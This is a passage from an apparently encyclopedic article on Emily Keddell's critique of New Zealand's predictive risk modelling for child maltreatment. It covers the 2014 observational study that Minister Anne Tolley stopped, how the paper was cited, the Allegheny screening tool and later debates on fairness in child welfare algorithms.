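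### Help for everyone or for a few

Keddell's proposals draw on a distinction between two policy orientations. Child protection focuses on investigating individual families and protecting children from harm by their parents, while child welfare focuses on supporting families and improving children's living conditions. A high score could lead to suspicion under the first and practical help under the second, so the ethics of the model depend partly on the system that uses it.

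Keddell would therefore put universal services first. Agencies could then use the model on whole populations, to decide where services should go, or on individual families that had consented. In 2016 she again preferred planning by area, and noted that the reviewers Fluke, Wulczyn and Shlonsky had also recommended it. She called for less poverty, adequate housing, better mental health, addiction and domestic violence services, and family support that people could reach through universal services. She argued that the families with the highest scores were probably already known to the authorities, so the main problem was how to help them.

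Planning by area avoids labelling individual parents, but it does not solve the measurement problem. If Midlands offices substantiate abuse more readily than Canterbury offices, Midlands will look more dangerous than it is on a map of findings. Differences between offices could distort a comparison of regions even more than a ranking of families within one town. But the mistake would do less harm, because giving a region too much money for family services would not cast suspicion on any particular parent. Keddell also pointed to work at the Treasury that used a range of poor outcomes, which would make the results less dependent on substantiations.

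Dare had already argued against relying on universal services. New Zealand offered every family health checks and support from nurses and community health workers until a child turned five, but this had not solved the problem of maltreatment. More intensive visits might make families trust the nurses less. They would also mean spending a great deal of money on children in no particular danger and imposing an intrusive programme on their parents.

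Cost is a serious obstacle to offering home visiting to every family. The Auckland team estimated that its example programme would cost $8,210 per child. If half the families of the roughly 63,000 children in the ministry's 2010 birth group accepted, the total would be about $259 million, compared with $13.5 million for the top two risk deciles. Dare therefore recommended offering intensive help to high-risk families while keeping the existing universal services. He was wary of fixing the cut-off at the top two deciles because a wider or narrower group might benefit more.

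He argues well against intensive home visits for everyone, but he does not answer Keddell's case for reducing poverty. He mentions that universal help might address poverty, then discusses only programmes like the nurses' visits. Higher incomes and better housing would not require anyone to inspect a family, and they would benefit children who were never going to be abused.

The two proposals are compatible except on when to ask for consent. Keddell would seek it before an agency calculated a family's score, while Dare would let parents decide only whether to accept help.

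## How the paper was received and cited

### The trial the minister stopped

By late 2014 the Ministry of Social Development wanted to test its model on about 60,000 babies born in 2015. It proposed to score them, leave the scores unused for two years, and then check how many of the high-scoring children had come to the authorities' attention. McLean, in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, describes the plan from official documents. Researchers would have linked maternity, benefit and child protection records every week or fortnight. They would also have compared the infants the model flagged with district health boards' lists of infants whose parents seemed to need intensive help. The ministry asked the ethics committee to hear its application in secret.

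Anne Tolley had just replaced Paula Bennett as minister. The ministry's briefing paper asked her only to note progress, but she wrote on it "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" and stopped the study in November 2014. Ballantyne (2021) points out in *Not on My Watch!*, a master's thesis on the affair, that the public did not learn of this until July 2015.

Tolley understood "observational study" to mean that officials would withhold help from high-risk children to see whether harm followed. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, a teaching case that draws on interviews with Tolley, Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022) write that the ministry did not intend to do this. Dare, who wrote that "science collided with politics, and politics won," objected at the time that the children would have received the same services without the study.

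Dare seems to have been right about the services, since no child would have lost help, but that does not fully answer Tolley. According to RNZ, in *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), the briefing paper itself warned that information about a very high-risk child might sit in the ministry's system without anyone acting on it. How bad that would be depends on how reliable the information was, which the study was supposed to find out.

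Vaithianathan, the original model's lead designer, also disliked the plan. She told RNZ she expected tragedies among the children under observation, and did not know how anyone would explain having known of the risk since the children were born. She doubted the study would teach researchers anything they could not learn from past records. Susan Morton, who ran a long-term study of 7,000 New Zealand children, said such research could be done ethically. Her own team had a procedure for getting services to families that seemed at risk.

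### Did Keddell influence the decision?

There is no evidence that Keddell's paper influenced Tolley's decision. It came out online the same year, so Tolley or her officials could have read it, and the ethics application acknowledged "mixed reactions" from academics and practitioners. But Bukowitz and O'Loughlin never mention Keddell, and Tolley gave them her own reasons in 2021. She thought the bureaucrats and academics who developed the model knew little about what happened in practice. She preferred solutions that came from communities, and said she could have named the ten families in her electorate that took up the most ministry time. She also doubted that the government had ever won a "social licence" (broad public acceptance) for the model.

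Tolley's first objection was that officials might have a forecast and fail to act on it, whereas Keddell worried about them acting on forecasts about parents who had done nothing wrong.

Keddell and Tolley agreed more about what would happen if the model were used. Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015), a page from a family violence information service, quotes Tolley asking whether anyone wanted "people with clipboards knocking on people's doors" to tell them their children would end up in prison. Tolley's concern about social licence also resembles Keddell's about consent, although the public could accept a scheme that a particular mother had never agreed to. Unsurprisingly for a minister in that government, Tolley did not take up the charge of neoliberalism.

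Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at Keddell's university, took a position much closer to hers. The ministry had commissioned him and Aron Shlonsky, a professor at the University of Melbourne, to give the ethics committee opposing views. Pierse called the study largely an "excuse for inaction" on poverty and its effects. He thought that the model would at best repeat what the child protection agency already knew or believed, and might draw attention away from families with the means to hide abuse. McLean does not say in the report whether Pierse had read Keddell's paper.

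Shlonsky found the protocol "very compelling" and thought a model could reduce individual bias. But he shared two of Keddell's worries. He advised testing each type of maltreatment separately and warned that successful targeting could lead to fewer universal services. He and Keddell co-edited a 2023 handbook on decision making in social work, which appears in her University of Otago publication list.

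### The smaller test

The ministry had also planned to test how social workers used the scores. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin write that Tolley stopped this work too, while Ballantyne writes that she let it proceed. McLean writes that the ministry got approval for such a test after the larger study had stopped, which may explain the difference.

The test was expected to use 20 old cases with the names removed. One group of intake social workers, who decide what to do about new reports, would see the risk score and receive training in its use. Another group would see the case information without a score. The ministry would compare both groups' decisions with those of an expert panel. It expected to spend up to $100,000 and finish in early 2016. A test of 20 cases might reveal how social workers misread a score, but it is far too small to show whether scores make children safer.

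In December 2014 the ministry had also told Tolley that any live system at the agency's contact centre would combine a child's records only after someone had reported a concern and a social worker had asked for the information, and that it would not keep a list of high-need children.

Vaithianathan was disappointed by the limited plans for the model. In *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool* (2015), published by her university, AUT, she said that using it after someone already suspected abuse was "worlds away" from identifying children early enough to prevent abuse. She compared the original idea to walking through a maternity ward and finding the one child in five with ten times the chance of maltreatment of all the others combined. In the published figures for the Auckland model, the risk for children in the top two deciles was roughly four times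 that of the other children on benefits, with about 37 per cent having a finding by age five, against about 9 per cent. She may have been referring to the ministry's later version.

Brendan Boyle, who headed the ministry at the time, told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin that social workers responded badly when his team talked about a "background risk indicator", and better when it talked about where to send scarce help.

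### Who cites the paper, and for what

Keddell's paper soon became a standard reference for doubts about the model. Vine listed it in 2015 alongside the ministry's studies, Dare's review and other articles for and against the model. The blog Re-Imagining Social Work recommended it that year beneath an item on the ministry's retreat. Keddell was a founding member of the group that runs the blog, so the recommendation was not independent.

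Some social work scholars cite the paper without using its argument. Hyslop (2016), in *Where to social work in a brave new neoliberal Aotearoa?*, mentions it once, as an example of writing about big data and prediction, and makes a harsher argument of his own. He sees the search for high-risk families as part of a long history of policing the poor, and compares it to the distinction between the deserving and undeserving poor in the English Poor Law of 1834. Keddell had concluded only that the model could serve neoliberal politics.

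Ballantyne engages more closely with Keddell's paper, using it to argue that a high-risk label can add to the pressure on struggling families, and that false positives would burden marginalised communities most, especially Māori families. He also criticises Dare's review for concentrating on overall harms and benefits. He argues that a policy can do more good than harm on balance and still be unjust to the people it harms.

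This is a fair challenge to any defence that relies on totals. Ballantyne is less fair in suggesting that such reasoning assumes a benevolent state, because Dare had discussed Mill's warning that governments abuse preventive powers and had recommended limits on the model's use.

Keddell had borrowed a test for screening programmes from Eileen Munro. In *Predictive analytics in child protection*, Munro (2019) briefly cites the 2015 paper among works by authors who worry about harm to families, and also cites more optimistic authors. She does not discuss Keddell's reasoning. Munro herself thinks prediction may be acceptable for some decisions and not for others.

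American campaigners also used Keddell's work, though probably not this paper. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2016), which opposes needless removal of children from their families, called predictive analytics "data-nuking poor families". It relied on a "detailed analysis" by Keddell that it presented as new in May 2016. This was most likely her 2016 *Policy Quarterly* article.

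Defenders of prediction have mostly argued with politicians rather than with Keddell. In *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*, Crampton (2023), an economist writing for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, blames Tolley for killing a valuable New Zealand invention and the Labour government that followed for showing even less interest in it. He does not mention Keddell. He bases his case on what happened when the designers took their work to the United States.

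### From births to telephone calls

Vaithianathan's team went to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where it helped build the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone calls to report possible maltreatment, the tool draws on hundreds of pieces of data about the people involved. Barmomanesh (2025) explains in *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models* that it produces a score for the long-term chance that the child will be involved with the child welfare system. Call screeners use the score to help them decide how to respond to the report.

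Scoring only children who have already been referred to an agency answers Keddell's objection to acting before anyone has raised a concern. It also reduces the privacy problem. Munro notes that such tools have typically used data that the professional could see anyway, and that the law in many places relaxes confidentiality in child protection cases. Scoring every newborn needs a stronger justification, though the parents in a reported family have not agreed to a score either.

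Waiting until a family is reported can also make the predictions more precise. Munro gives the example of a test that detects 90 per cent of abusive families and correctly clears 80 per cent of the others. If 10 in every 100 families are abusive, the test flags 27, of whom only 9 are abusive. If 40 in every 100 were abusive, the same test would flag 48, of whom 36 would be abusive. Abuse is more common among reported families than in the general population, so an equally accurate test used only on reported families gives fewer false alarms for each abusive family it detects.

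Each false alarm in call screening may do more damage, though. Dare had defended the newborn model partly by arguing that a wrongly flagged family would only be offered help, which it could refuse. A family wrongly flagged in call screening may be investigated. It might have been investigated without the score too, so the fair test is to compare errors made with the score to those screeners make on their own.

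Keddell's doubts about the data remain. In a 2015 post on Re-Imagining Social Work, she described a "visibility bias" in reports: families on benefits, or with children at schools that have social workers, meet more people who are likely to report them. She accepted that poverty raises the risk of abuse but thought the reports exaggerated the difference. A tool that scores only reported families starts with this bias. The Allegheny tool also predicts future contact with the system, which depends partly on what officials do.

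Crampton writes that a randomised trial of "the system" found a one-third fall in child hospitalisations, and that scores led to more help for high-risk white families and less contact with the authorities for low-risk black families. He does not name the trial or say where it took place. A fall of that size would be a strong answer to Keddell's complaint that nobody had shown benefits large enough to justify the harms. However, the result would apply to families who had already been reported, and New Zealand had planned to score families who had not been.

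Allegheny returned to newborns in 2020 with Hello Baby, its voluntary prevention programme. Official support in the United States has also grown. In March 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief on the opportunities of predictive risk modelling. FREOPP, an American think tank, called the brief a "landmark".

### Keddell's later work

Keddell has kept writing about prediction, with more attention to fairness. In a 2019 article, which Ballantyne discusses at length, she separated questions of statistical fairness from wider questions of social justice and human rights. She repeated that a model fitted to official decisions reproduces whatever influenced those decisions. She also objected that using a risk score means judging people by their resemblance to others. Social workers also reason from earlier cases, but they can ask a family about its circumstances.

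In her doctoral thesis, Barmomanesh built models from New Zealand's linked government records and adjusted them to bring the error rates for Māori and other children closer together. One statistical difficulty was that this conflicted with calibration, which means that a given score should correspond to the same chance of the outcome in every group. When official concerns are more common in one group, an imperfect model generally cannot have both equal error rates and good calibration, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

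Keddell also compared predictive tools in New Zealand, England and Denmark with Jørgensen, Webb and Ballantyne. Ballantyne's thesis cites the comparison for influences common to all three countries: business-style management of public services, faith in technology to modernise them, and more child-centred policies. These shared influences make the New Zealand plan look less like the product of one government's benefit reforms, which had been Keddell's best evidence in 2015.

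More recently she has studied where the data come from, with publications since 2023 on how school staff and police decide to report children and how families experience being reported. This research could test for the visibility bias that she earlier inferred mainly from other evidence.

Keddell gives her current position in *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare*, an encyclopedia entry published in June 2026. She still objects to false positives, biased records and secrecy, and says that risk scores are not necessarily more accurate than people. As in 2015, she suggests getting families' consent, and she adds "design justice", an approach that involves the people a tool will affect in designing it. But she now writes that such measures can only partly address these concerns. This is more critical than the 2015 paper, where she treated the model as a tool that might be useful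 under a different policy.

Front-line workers may be less troubled than academics. Eiermann and colleagues found that the Colorado caseworkers they studied often disagreed with the scores, but they found no principled resistance to using them. Academic criticism continues. In *Beware the algorithm*, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) reviewed 37 studies of prediction in children's services and warned that models fitted to data from unequal systems may deepen the inequality.

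### The question returns to New Zealand

In March 2026 the website The Conversation published *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?*, an article on the opportunities and dangers of using predictive tools more actively. It starts from the strain on social workers, whereas the government's aim in 2012 was to find children whom nobody had reported. An overloaded agency needs help choosing among the reports it already has, which is closer to what the Allegheny tool does.

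Aroturuki Tamariki's *Responding to reports of concern* concludes that New Zealand does not yet have a child protection system that can always respond when needed, and warns that more reports could add to the pressure on it. The government has so far chosen to share information between agencies. Scoop's *Progress On Improvements To Children's System* (2026) describes a hub where staff from several agencies look for risks to children whose only parent or carer has gone to prison or is in custody awaiting trial or sentence. By 29 April it had responded to 73 reports about 110 children. The hub starts with a known event in a child's life, so it avoids Keddell's objection to singling out families by a forecast. A risk score might help staff decide which reports to take up first, but children would still wait if there were too few social workers to visit them.
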